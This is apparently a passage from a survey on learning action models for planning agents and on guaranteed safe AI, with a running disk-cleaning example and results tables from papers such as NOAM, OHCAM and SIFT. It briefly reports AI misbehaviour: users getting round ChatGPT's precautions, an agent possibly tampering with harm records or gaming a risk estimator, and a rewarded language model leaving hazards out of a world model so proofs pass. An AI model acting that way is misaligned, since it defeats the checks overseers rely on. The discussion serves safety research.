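| GPT-OSS-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35b | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, no reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |

A test that checked only for solvability would have counted the problems in the fourth column as successes, including 49 of the 60 for which Qwen had a plan. Without the reviewer, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 93 to 40 per cent in the ring domain but rose from 75 to 85 per cent in the Tower of Hanoi domain, so the reviewer does not always help. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance. A few of the failures may also come from a separate step that translates each plan into the environment's own action names, although 98 per cent of the correct plans used to check this step still worked after translation.

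The reviewer's success depends on whether the obstacle is visible in the plan. Anyone who imagines a stack of rings can see that the bottom one is stuck. But the plan "archive f, then delete f" looks sensible, and a reviewer would object only if it considered how full the tape was.

### Where the trusted model comes from

The environments in that experiment and the comparisons in all the benchmarks above rely on correct PDDL models. A developer who already had a correct model of a new domain would use it, so two-way validation is most useful for choosing among methods of writing models. If a method does well on 24 domains with known correct models, a developer has some reason to use it on another domain, provided that domain is no harder and its description is no vaguer.

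It can also help with a single model when the developer has something partly trustworthy to compare the model with. An engineer who rewrites a model to make it faster or easier to read can check the new version against the old one. Two teams can also write models independently and compare them. Every disagreement reveals an error in at least one of the models. But if both teams forgot that tapes fill up, the comparison won't reveal that omission.

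A model from Safe Action Model learning can be used to show that a candidate model is too restrictive, but not that it is too permissive. If the learning assumptions hold, every plan the learned model allows works in reality, so a candidate that rules out one of those plans is wrong. But when the learned model rules out a candidate's plan, the reason may be a superfluous precondition such as "night".

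The remaining way to test the model is to carry out its plans in the world. If n plans, drawn at random from those the agent will need, all succeed, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A claim of less than one failure in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 plans that all succeed, and even that rate would be too high for the disk-cleaning agent. The plans must also be independent, so a hundred variations on two problems do not count as a hundred plans.

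Testing can be more efficient if the developer chooses the situations instead of waiting for them to arise. One attempt to archive a file on a full tape is enough to reveal the missing free-space precondition, as long as somebody then checks whether the file is there. This attempt does no harm if the developer uses a spare tape and has a second copy of the file, but the equivalent test for a robot inside a patient's body would be a failed operation.

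## Can an agent learn what fails without causing failures?

An agent that learns its own action model must either try actions that might fail or go without learning when they fail. Successful traces don't show where an action stops working, so a cautious learner keeps superfluous preconditions, such as "night" for an action it has only seen succeed at night, and rejects some plans that would work.

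Under the assumptions of Safe Action Model learning, an agent cannot extend its learned model without risking a failed action. Wherever the model allows an action, it already predicts the result correctly, so carrying out the action there adds nothing to the model. In every other state, the action fails in at least one possible world that fits all the traces. The agent can still try to have few failures, or to have them where they do no harm.

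### NOAM's two models

*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) describes NOAM, an agent that starts with no traces and keeps two models. Its safe model comes from N-SAM\*, the cautious learner for numeric domains described earlier. Its optimistic model allows an action unless past failures give a reason to forbid it. For each new problem, NOAM first looks for a plan with the safe model and, if there is none, tries the optimistic one. If it still has no plan, or if a step fails, it explores.

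When an action fails, at least one of its real preconditions must have been false. NOAM lists every literal that was false at the time and crosses out those that earlier successes have ruled out. At least one of the remaining literals must be a precondition. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent archives one file at night, then fails to archive another at noon on a full tape. Two candidates are left, so the optimistic model requires "tape-has-space or night". If the agent later succeeds at noon on a tape with space, "night" is ruled out and only "tape-has-space" remains. The optimistic model still allows archiving with the drive offline, because the agent has not yet failed at that.

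The failure does not change the safe model. The model already required both tape-has-space and "night", and a failure can only confirm that one of its conditions belongs there. Only the later success at noon removes "night". Mordoch and colleagues prove the same for numeric preconditions made up of linear inequalities. In the earlier example, the safe model did not allow the agent to archive a 4 GB file with 35 GB free, because that point lay outside the triangle of successes. If the agent now fails to archive a 9 GB file with 8 GB free, it still cannot be sure about the 4 GB file, because another limit might exclude that case. The best safe precondition is still the convex hull of the successes, however many failures the agent has seen.

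NOAM therefore explores by looking for actions whose outcome is uncertain. It skips actions that the safe model allows, since they are certain to work, and actions that are certain to fail according to its records.

The experiments covered nine numeric domains, each with 80 training problems and 20 test problems, and were repeated over five splits. The table shows the test outcomes as percentages. Most of the optimistic model's remaining cases were timeouts.

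| Domain | Safe: solved | Safe: no plan | Safe: timed out | Optimistic: solved | Optimistic: plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Depots | 71 | 2 | 27 | 94 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Farmland | 95 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 5 |
| Pogo stick | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 76 |
| Rovers | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 0 |
| Sailing | 71 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 17 |
| Satellite | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 2 |
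| Wooden sword | 96 | 4 | 0 | 93 | 7 |
| Average | 71 | 10 | 19 | 80 | 12 |

As the theorem requires, no plan made with the safe model contained an action that the agent could not carry out. In Farmland, 4 per cent of the problems ended with plans that ran but missed a numeric goal because of numerical imprecision. Across all nine domains, 29 per cent of the problems remained unsolved with the safe model, and in about two thirds of those the planner ran out of time rather than finding that there was no plan. In Driverlog, the share of problems solved with the safe model fell during training. Mordoch and colleagues suspect that the safe models had become too complex for the planner.

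The optimistic model's result for the pogo stick shows that precision alone can be a misleading measure of accuracy. Nearly all the actions the model allowed in the test states worked, so its precision rounds to 1.00, yet 76 per cent of the test problems ended with a failing plan. This is probably because a planner searches for any route to the goal, and the few states where the model wrongly allows an action can offer a short cut.

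Dropping a precondition can also expose a wrong effect. In the sword domain, the agent crafted sticks only when it had none, so in both learned models, crafting sets the number of sticks to four, when it actually adds four. The safe model required the agent to have no sticks, which made its prediction correct. The optimistic model had dropped this condition, so it made wrong predictions.

Caution can also slow learning. In Rovers, the agent solved 56 per cent of its training problems when it tried the safe model first, but 66 per cent when it always planned with the optimistic model. Mordoch and colleagues explain that plans from the safe model contain no informative actions. In seven of the nine domains, however, trying the safe model first worked better.

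In these experiments, failed actions carried no penalty. After failing to solve a problem, the agent explored until it had completed 100 successful steps or made 50,000 failed attempts. A failed action left the state unchanged, and the agent always noticed the failure. The disk-cleaning agent has neither guarantee. Its archive command fails without an error message, and a drive that overwrites old files does damage while appearing to work.

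Successful experiments can do harm too. If the operator only deleted files that were already on tape, the safe model requires a backup before deletion, and NOAM might test this condition by deleting a file that has no backup. The deletion would succeed and the unnecessary precondition would be removed from the safe model, but the user would have lost the file. A dont-disturb constraint would block this experiment, because the agent has already learned that deletion removes a file from the disk, but it could not block an experiment whose harm comes from an effect the agent has never observed.

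### OHCAM and the choice of experiments

If experiments are slow or risky, the agent should choose the ones it expects to learn the most from. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents a system called OHCAM that chooses experiments this way for actions whose effects depend on circumstances. In the paper's example, a robot that wipes a plate with a dirty sponge makes the plate dirtier, and if a can is standing on the plate, the robot knocks it off.

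OHCAM keeps many hypotheses about the conditions for each action and each effect. It scores a hypothesis h by

L(h) = |C| log α + E log ε,

where |C| is the number of conditions in h and E is the number of wrong predictions h has made. Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1, so every condition and every error lowers the score. With α set to 0.1, each additional condition makes a hypothesis ten times less probable at the outset, and OHCAM adopts it only if it improves the predictions enough. To choose an experiment, OHCAM works out what the plausible hypotheses predict for various actions, looking up to four steps ahead, and heads for the action on which they disagree most.

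This suits a command that fails silently. OHCAM can learn that archive(f) puts f on tape if the tape has space and does nothing otherwise. Hypotheses with and without this condition predict different results on a full tape, so archiving a file on one would help OHCAM choose between them. This experiment is reasonable on a spare tape, but it could destroy old backups if the drive overwrites them.

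In tests on six domains, OHCAM had 100 actions to learn each model. The planner then solved an average of 94 per cent of the test problems, which were harder than the training problems. Conditional-SAM, the safe learner for conditional effects described earlier, reached 58 per cent, although it learned from the traces of a planner that had the true model. Every action that OHCAM's models allowed in the test data was possible. This is encouraging but not guaranteed, because OHCAM leaves out any precondition that its data have not yet required.

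OHCAM's advantage came partly from planning speed. In the puzzle domain Nurikabe, Conditional-SAM's model predicted every test transition correctly, yet the planner solved none of the problems with it. Jewett and colleagues report that planning often timed out because the learned preconditions were so complex. They also compared two versions of the same model in CityCar, a domain about managing roads and traffic, and some tasks that the planner solved with minimal preconditions timed out with cautious ones. They mention this only in passing and do not say how many tasks were affected, but it is consistent with the timeouts in NOAM's results. Better planners could reduce these timeouts, but they could not find a plan that the model forbids.

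CityCar was also the hardest domain to learn, because one effect occurs only when the agent destroys a road while a car is on it. An exploring agent discovers this effect by causing it, which does no harm in a simulated city. Jewett and colleagues mainly measure how many tasks the finished model solves, not what went wrong while the agent was learning.

They also tested OHCAM on a real robot arm, where errors in perception and execution corrupted about 5 per cent of the data. A single false reading can make a safe learner discard a real precondition, but it only lowers the score of an OHCAM hypothesis. After 250 actions in each of two tabletop domains, OHCAM's models solved all 15 test tasks. Models without conditional effects solved 20 per cent of the tasks in one domain and 40 per cent in the other.

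### What the records have to contain

NOAM and OHCAM both start with a vocabulary, and both observe the whole state after every action and the objects each action involves. Real logs seldom contain all this information, and much research on action models is about learning them without some of it.

ARMS (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) learns from plans with most of the intermediate states missing. It turns the evidence into weighted logical constraints and looks for the model that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. FAMA (2019) treats learning as a planning problem whose solution is an action model that fits the observations. Sometimes it needs only the first and last states. NOLAM (2024) can learn from states that contain errors. Mordoch and colleagues point out that none of these methods guarantees that plans from the learned model will work.

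Logs may also leave out the objects involved in an action. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) uses the example of a sliding-tile puzzle whose log records actions only as moves such as "up". A STRIPS action also has to name the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. The paper's algorithm, SYNTH, finds conditions that single out each missing object, such as being the only blank cell, and it needs the states to do this.

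*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* goes further and learns from complete states and action names without arguments. It also considers logs that include failed actions without marking them as failures. If nothing changes after an action, a precondition may have been false, or the effects may have been true already. The learner therefore cannot use an unchanged state to rule out a precondition, and can correct its action model only from transitions that change something.

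### Inventing predicates from actions alone

All these methods need someone to supply the predicates, and a learner cannot keep tape-has-space if nobody has defined it. LOCM, a family of systems from the early 2010s, instead infers predicates from sequences of actions, with no states in the input. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) gives this approach a firmer theoretical basis with an algorithm called SIFT.

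Suppose each tape holds exactly one file. The action archive(f, t) copies file f to tape t, and erase(t) empties the tape. The log contains three successful actions:

archive(f, t), erase(t), archive(g, t)

SIFT proposes possible predicates by listing which actions might change them. It assumes that an effect always changes something, so no action makes a fact true that is true already, or false that is false already. Two successive changes to the same fact must then go in opposite directions. This gives a test for each proposal:

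- Suppose archive and erase both change some fact p(t) about the tape. The changes are then archive, erase, archive. They can alternate between making p(t) true and making it false, so SIFT keeps p.
- Suppose only archive changes some fact q(t). The two archive actions are then successive changes, and they would have to go in opposite directions. But an action has the same effect every time, so SIFT rejects q.

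If archive makes p(t) true, p(t) must be false beforehand, so "p(t) is false" becomes a precondition of archive. An engineer could read p(t) as "the tape is full". SIFT has found the missing precondition without observing any states or failures and without being given a predicate for tape space.

The inference depends on the log never showing two archive actions on the same tape without an erasure between them. If the tapes were larger and the operator erased them each time out of habit, p would still pass the test, but it would be as superfluous as "night". Every real predicate passes, but with too few traces, spurious ones do too. The cautious learner therefore faces the same dilemma when choosing its vocabulary of predicates.

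If a tape holds five files, the log will soon contain two archive actions in a row, and SIFT will reject p. Plain STRIPS actions cannot have an effect that occurs only sometimes, so the archive action cannot make the tape full only on the fifth file. The learned model would place no limit on archiving. If the log also named each file's slot on the tape, SIFT could learn that the slot has to be free.

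Gösgens and colleagues prove that SIFT is sound and complete. From a rich enough set of traces, it learns a model equivalent to the real one, meaning that both accept and reject the same action sequences. Each test takes time proportional to the length of the traces. LOCM is also fast but has no such guarantee, and it can miss preconditions. In one of their examples, an action requires and uses up two conditions, each set up by a different action. LOCM finds only one of them, because either is enough to explain why the action never occurs twice in a row, so the learned model allows action sequences that the real one rejects.

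SIFT's guarantee does not cover conditions that no action changes, and this gap matters for safety. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) defines equivalence so that a model rejects a sequence if an action needs a fact that an earlier action has removed and nothing has restored. If the operator never switches the drive on or off, the guarantee therefore does not cover the precondition drive-online.

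The 2026 paper extends the method to logs that leave out some of the objects. The extended algorithm, SIFT+, can infer which package an agent dropped if the log shows which one it picked up and the agent can hold only one. On average, the logs named only 55 per cent of the objects in the full STRIPS actions, and the researchers had chosen which objects to leave out so that the algorithm could recover them. In all 14 domains, the learned models classified every test sequence correctly, including sequences whose last action was impossible. Learning one of the domains took 31 hours.

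The theorem for SIFT+ also assumes that the agent can return to the starting state from any state it reaches. This condition is sufficient, and the algorithm also learned some domains that do not meet it. A domain where the agent can delete the only copy of a file does not meet it, so the theorem does not cover irreversible actions, which matter most for safety.

### Learning from images

A robot usually has camera images instead of a list of facts. Latplan, first described in 2017, learns from pairs of images and creates its own vocabulary, but people cannot read that vocabulary, so nobody could write a dont-disturb constraint in it. SIFT's invented predicates are easier to interpret because each comes with a list of the actions that change it.

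Later systems keep a human vocabulary and learn to recognise its predicates in the images. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) compared their system, NeSyAM, with an earlier one, ROSAME-I, on six sets of images. For each action-predicate pair, the systems had to classify the predicate as a precondition that stays true, a fact the action adds, a fact it deletes, or irrelevant. The predicate was relevant in 90 of the 191 pairs and irrelevant in the other 101. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

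| Images | NeSyAM, relevant pairs (of 90) | ROSAME-I, relevant pairs (of 90) | NeSyAM, irrelevant pairs (of 101) | ROSAME-I, irrelevant pairs (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90 | 87 | 28 | 96 |
| Random parts hidden | 88 | 61 | 36 | 46 |
| Parts relevant to the action hidden | 89 | 68 | 24 | 59 |

NeSyAM infers a whole sequence of events, so it can often fill in a fact hidden in one image. ROSAME-I, which compares neighbouring images, got about a third of the relevant pairs wrong when random parts were hidden. But NeSyAM gave most of the irrelevant predicates a role in the action. Kikaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ambiguity of successful traces, which show what was true when an action worked but not what the action needed.

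*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) also removes the record of which actions the agent took. A neural network then has to guess the states, the actions and the model together, and its guesses can reinforce one another even when they are all wrong. To prevent this, an optimisation program regularly takes three or four traces and finds the logically consistent account closest to the network's guesses. The network then trains on that account. With 2,000 traces per domain, the method recovered the true action model without error in all six settings. The images were simple, and each one fully determined the state.

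These methods differ in what the records contain and in what people still have to provide.

| Method | Records | People also supply |
|---|---|---|
| ARMS, FAMA | Actions, the first and last states, sometimes facts in between | Predicates |
| NOAM, OHCAM | Actions, their success or failure, every state | Predicates |
| SYNTH | Actions with some of their objects, every state | Predicates |
| SIFT | Actions with all their objects | No predicates |
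| SIFT+ | Actions with some of their objects | No predicates |
| NeSyAM | Actions, images, the last state | Predicates |
| Xi and colleagues | Images, the first and last states | Predicates, action names, types of object |

### Simulators

A simulator lets the agent fail without doing damage. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs each candidate action through a forward model, which predicts the next several steps. The agent discards any action predicted to break a safety condition during those steps, and it defers if none is left. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that uses its failures in game environments to correct its model. When a prediction turns out wrong, the agent stops its plan, collects related counterexamples and repairs the model.

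A simulator has its own errors, and the most dangerous are false successes. If its programmer forgot that tapes fill up, the agent will record a success on a full simulated tape, and even a Safe Action Model learner will then drop the precondition tape-has-space. False failures do much less harm, because failures never change the safe model. A developer could therefore use simulated failures to replace some real experiments, but let only real successes remove a precondition.

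*Outcome-Aware Agents* describes a way to locate some of a forward model's errors. The planner predicts the next state as if the agent had done nothing, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and lets the model continue from there. If this improves the predictions, the model was handling actions wrongly. Any remaining errors are in how the model predicts the world will develop afterwards. The method is exact in the paper's own environments, but it requires the developer to know what each action sets. For the disk-cleaning agent, the method would write on-tape(f) into the simulated state even when the tape was full, so deleting f would look safe.

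Except in the robot tests, NOAM and OHCAM learned in simulators that ran on correct, hand-written action models. Their results show how quickly an agent can recover a model that somebody has already written. They provide less evidence about domains for which no such model exists.

### Demonstrations and old failures

An agent that learns from human demonstrations does not have to experiment, and the risk falls on people who know what they are doing. But skilled people avoid situations in which actions fail, and they have habits. A cautious learner turns those habits into preconditions, as it did with "night". A learner that prefers simple explanations can infer too few preconditions. Under OHCAM's scoring rule, if every recorded archive action succeeded, the highest-scoring hypothesis is that archiving has no preconditions.

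Jewett and colleagues found that the 100 actions OHCAM took itself were about as useful to it as expert demonstrations. The expert was a planner that had the true model and took some random actions to make the data more varied. Human operators would probably vary their behaviour less, so a learner might learn less from their traces about which conditions are unnecessary.

Operators can deliberately vary their demonstrations. Archiving one file at noon removes "night" from the model's preconditions for archiving, with little risk if the operator already knows that the time of day is irrelevant. An operator can also tell the agent that archiving fails on a full tape. The agent then has the precondition without any failure, but a person has in effect written that part of the model by hand.

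Many systems also have records of past failures. Years of error messages from a backup program could give NOAM's optimistic model many of its preconditions before the agent's first action, and keep the agent from repeating experiments that are bound to fail. Such records would not contain silent failures, the kind that made the disk-cleaning agent lose its file.

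## Can guarantees for advanced AI rest on such models?

The disk-cleaning agent needs a correct model of two commands and a tape drive, and its engineer still got the model wrong. Some researchers hope to prove that far more capable AI systems are safe, including systems that drive cars, give medical advice or design molecules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI and argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

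A guaranteed safe system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. Weld and Etzioni's planner had all three on a small scale: an action model, dont-disturb constraints, and a test that compares each action's effects with the constraints.

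The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, though it need not describe everything. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification is that it rejects any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, so the world model has to describe how molecular structures relate to disease.

### A scale of world models

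Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings people cannot inspect |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models; developers test whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have written |
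| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

For the disk-cleaning agent, "never issue a delete command" could be a Level 5 guarantee, because a developer can prove it from the agent's code without knowing anything about disks. Guaranteeing "never lose a file" requires a world model, because a tape drive may overwrite a file without a delete command.

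Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to reach Level 4 or 5, and they mention aircraft controllers as a case where engineers know or control the environment. This seems generous, because nobody proved that the models in NASA's Remote Agent followed from the laws of physics, so they would fit Level 3 at best. A model learned from data would be Level 2, or Level 4 if it passed further checks. A world model that a language model writes as a program could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A single system can also combine levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

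The ranking assumes success, which at Level 3 depends on the auditors. If they forget that tapes fill up, a Level 3 model can be missing the same precondition as the disk-cleaning agent's model.

### Safeguarded AI and learned models that a verifier can check

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. The programme's research teams include experts in category theory, formal verification and sociotechnical integration, according to its *Funded projects* page. ARIA's site marks the programme's funding as open.

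Much of the research is still at an early stage. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) presents verifiable learned world models as a goal for future work. Existing methods for verifying an agent while it learns require an accurate model of whatever matters to safety, require exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, or work only in small domains.

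Delgrange proposes that an agent should keep estimating how reliable its model is in each part of its environment. Suppose a delivery robot has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. Safe Action Model learning similarly does not permit actions where the traces provide no evidence.

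When the robot meets something new, a language model would write a world model for it as a program. A verifier would check the program against the specification, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise it. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model for programs that pass. That could be dangerous unless someone also compared the programs with the real warehouse, because leaving forklifts out of the model makes it easier to prove that the robot avoids collisions.

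### Bounding harm over many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, avoid relying on a single model. They compare their method to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. The others could outvote that member. But if the committee allows an action only when its most pessimistic member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk is acceptable too.

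Some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the method gives each theory a weight. The weights start as prior probabilities and change with each observation according to Bayes' rule. The system ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is then

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories.

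If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories is never lower than the true one, for any proposed action at any time. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, if the observations come from the true theory, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, its weight always stays above α. Since the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always counts as plausible, so its estimate of harm is always among those from which the highest is taken.

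Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has archived files only on tapes with space, and considers three theories about a full tape.

| What archiving does on a full tape | Weight | Chance that archiving and then deleting f loses a file |
|---|---|---|
| Copies f as usual | 97% | 0% |
| Writes nothing | 2% | 100% |
| Overwrites the oldest file | 1% | 100% |

The weights have not changed since the start, because all three theories predict the same results on tapes with space. The average chance of harm is 3 per cent, so a developer who accepted an average risk of up to 5 per cent would let the agent proceed. If the second theory is true and δ is 5 per cent, the bound requires an α below 0.001. With α that small, all three theories count as plausible, so the highest chance of harm among them is 100 per cent and the agent leaves the file alone.

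The guarantee depends on the true theory having some prior weight. If the developer had listed only the first theory, the agent would have deleted the file with full confidence. A developer can include many more theories, but each will have less weight. If the true theory had a prior weight of one in a billion, α would have to be below one in 20 billion. Strange theories that forbid harmless actions would then also count as plausible. No one knows the true theory's weight in advance, so choosing α involves a guess.

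Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions. A hidden string of ten bits determines how rewarding each action is, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. The setup imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail allowed almost no actions, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories. The 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at the start, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024. The true theory was always among the candidates, which made the test more favourable.

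The method does not require anyone to write a safety constraint, but it needs data about harm. Bengio and colleagues point out a difficulty that an agent with silent failures would also face. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the theory that predicts harm from one that predicts recorded harm. If the records later become wrong, the evidence will favour the second theory. With a small enough α, both theories will very likely remain plausible until the first error, so an agent can avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

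Developers would have to solve several problems before they could use the bound in practice. Calculating exact weights for any large set of theories takes too much computation, so a neural network would probably have to estimate them. The agent might then learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Why sceptics doubt the world model

Sceptics doubt that anyone can model the physical and social world well enough for such proofs. In their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

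Attackers can exploit whatever the model leaves out. A proof can guarantee that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "world-spec gap". Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

A proof about a wrong model can also create false confidence. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark in which a language model had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The language model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem has no counterexample, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof of it. Similarly, if a world model contains a contradiction, a verifier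 can prove that every plan is safe.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but not very confident on hearing that someone has formally verified a system, because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is to choose systems that are easy to model. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety argues that engineers need not verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems for verification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. Choosing such systems avoids much of the qualification problem but also narrows the guarantees. For example, a proof that a chip works only in one building does not limit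 what an AI system does with the chip there.

Another reply is to include uncertainty in the model. The guarantee then has the same form as SPICE's. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε, and records from ordinary conditions may provide little evidence about unusual ones.

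For people and other complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without probabilities and proving that the AI system is safe whichever occurs. An engineer could apply this to the disk-cleaning agent by specifying that archiving may or may not copy the file. The agent would then have to read the tape before deleting the original. This protects the file against every cause of a failed copy, including causes nobody has thought of, but not against outcomes missing from the list, such as the loss of an older file.

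Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a verifier has to rule out harm from every action it allows, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can choose one whose results are easy to predict. A system can also do harm because its model is wrong, as the disk-cleaning agent did.

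Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not help with conditions that a model's writers left out.

AI could help find such omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates give different results. Developers could compare world models in the same way and test the real system wherever two models' predictions differ.

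Language models still make serious mistakes when they write models of real software. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to model etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several computers in agreement. Claude wrote a specification close to the one in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but bore little relation to etcd's code. Across frontier language models, the specifications scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

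Developers can detect many such errors by running the software. Tolmach and Klaus recommend giving the model and the program the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes AI-assisted models of two Raft libraries, including etcd's. It also introduces trace validation, which checks whether a model allows the behaviour recorded from the real program. These methods work well for software because developers can run it millions of times without harming anyone, which they cannot do with a city or an epidemic.

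### The proofs about 123 software libraries

The largest recent test of whether AI can make proofs easier to produce also comes from software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

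The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each test became a theorem covering every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. The work took a few weeks. Experts needed years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, but they proved the much stronger property that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

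The Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, while Keles gives it as a billion. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks each step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it does no harm in this kind of work if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

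The theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. They do not cover larger inputs or other ways of calling the libraries. Because the proofs are about compiled code, users of that code do not have to trust the compiler. But the proofs do not apply to the code run by most personal computers, which have x86 processors and need different compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about the behaviour of a complete x86 program under Linux, and notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

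### What cheap proof leaves to people

Three weeks before Anthropic published its results, Tolmach and Klaus argued that as proofs became easier to produce, the bottleneck had moved to choosing the model, the specification and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the library proofs are consistent with it. People had already done much of the difficult work by designing the RISC-V instruction set, documenting its rules and writing the fuzz tests. "Does not crash" also means the same thing for every library. In another part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows a published standard, which is also a specification that people wrote.

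A proof that the disk-cleaning agent's archive command never crashes would not have saved the file. When the tape is full, the command writes nothing and returns normally, which satisfies the theorem. The engineer would need a stronger specification, such as "whenever the command returns normally, f is on tape". If the model of the drive included the tape's capacity, any attempt to prove this from the command's code would fail at the branch for a full tape. The engineer would then know to add tape-has-space to the preconditions.

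Proofs that are easy to produce could therefore become a new source of action models for software. A language model could propose preconditions for each command and try to prove from the command's code that they are sufficient. Unlike a log of successful executions, a proof would also cover situations that have never occurred. The developer would still have to specify the effects that matter, including that older files remain on the tape, but would not need to list all the preconditions in advance.

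The proof would still depend on a model of everything the code relies on. Anthropic's project needed a model of a processor and an operating system, which engineers had designed to follow fixed rules. A proof that a backup will be readable next year would also need a model of how magnetic tape wears out. Engineers would have to measure real tapes to build that model, even if proofs became faster to produce.
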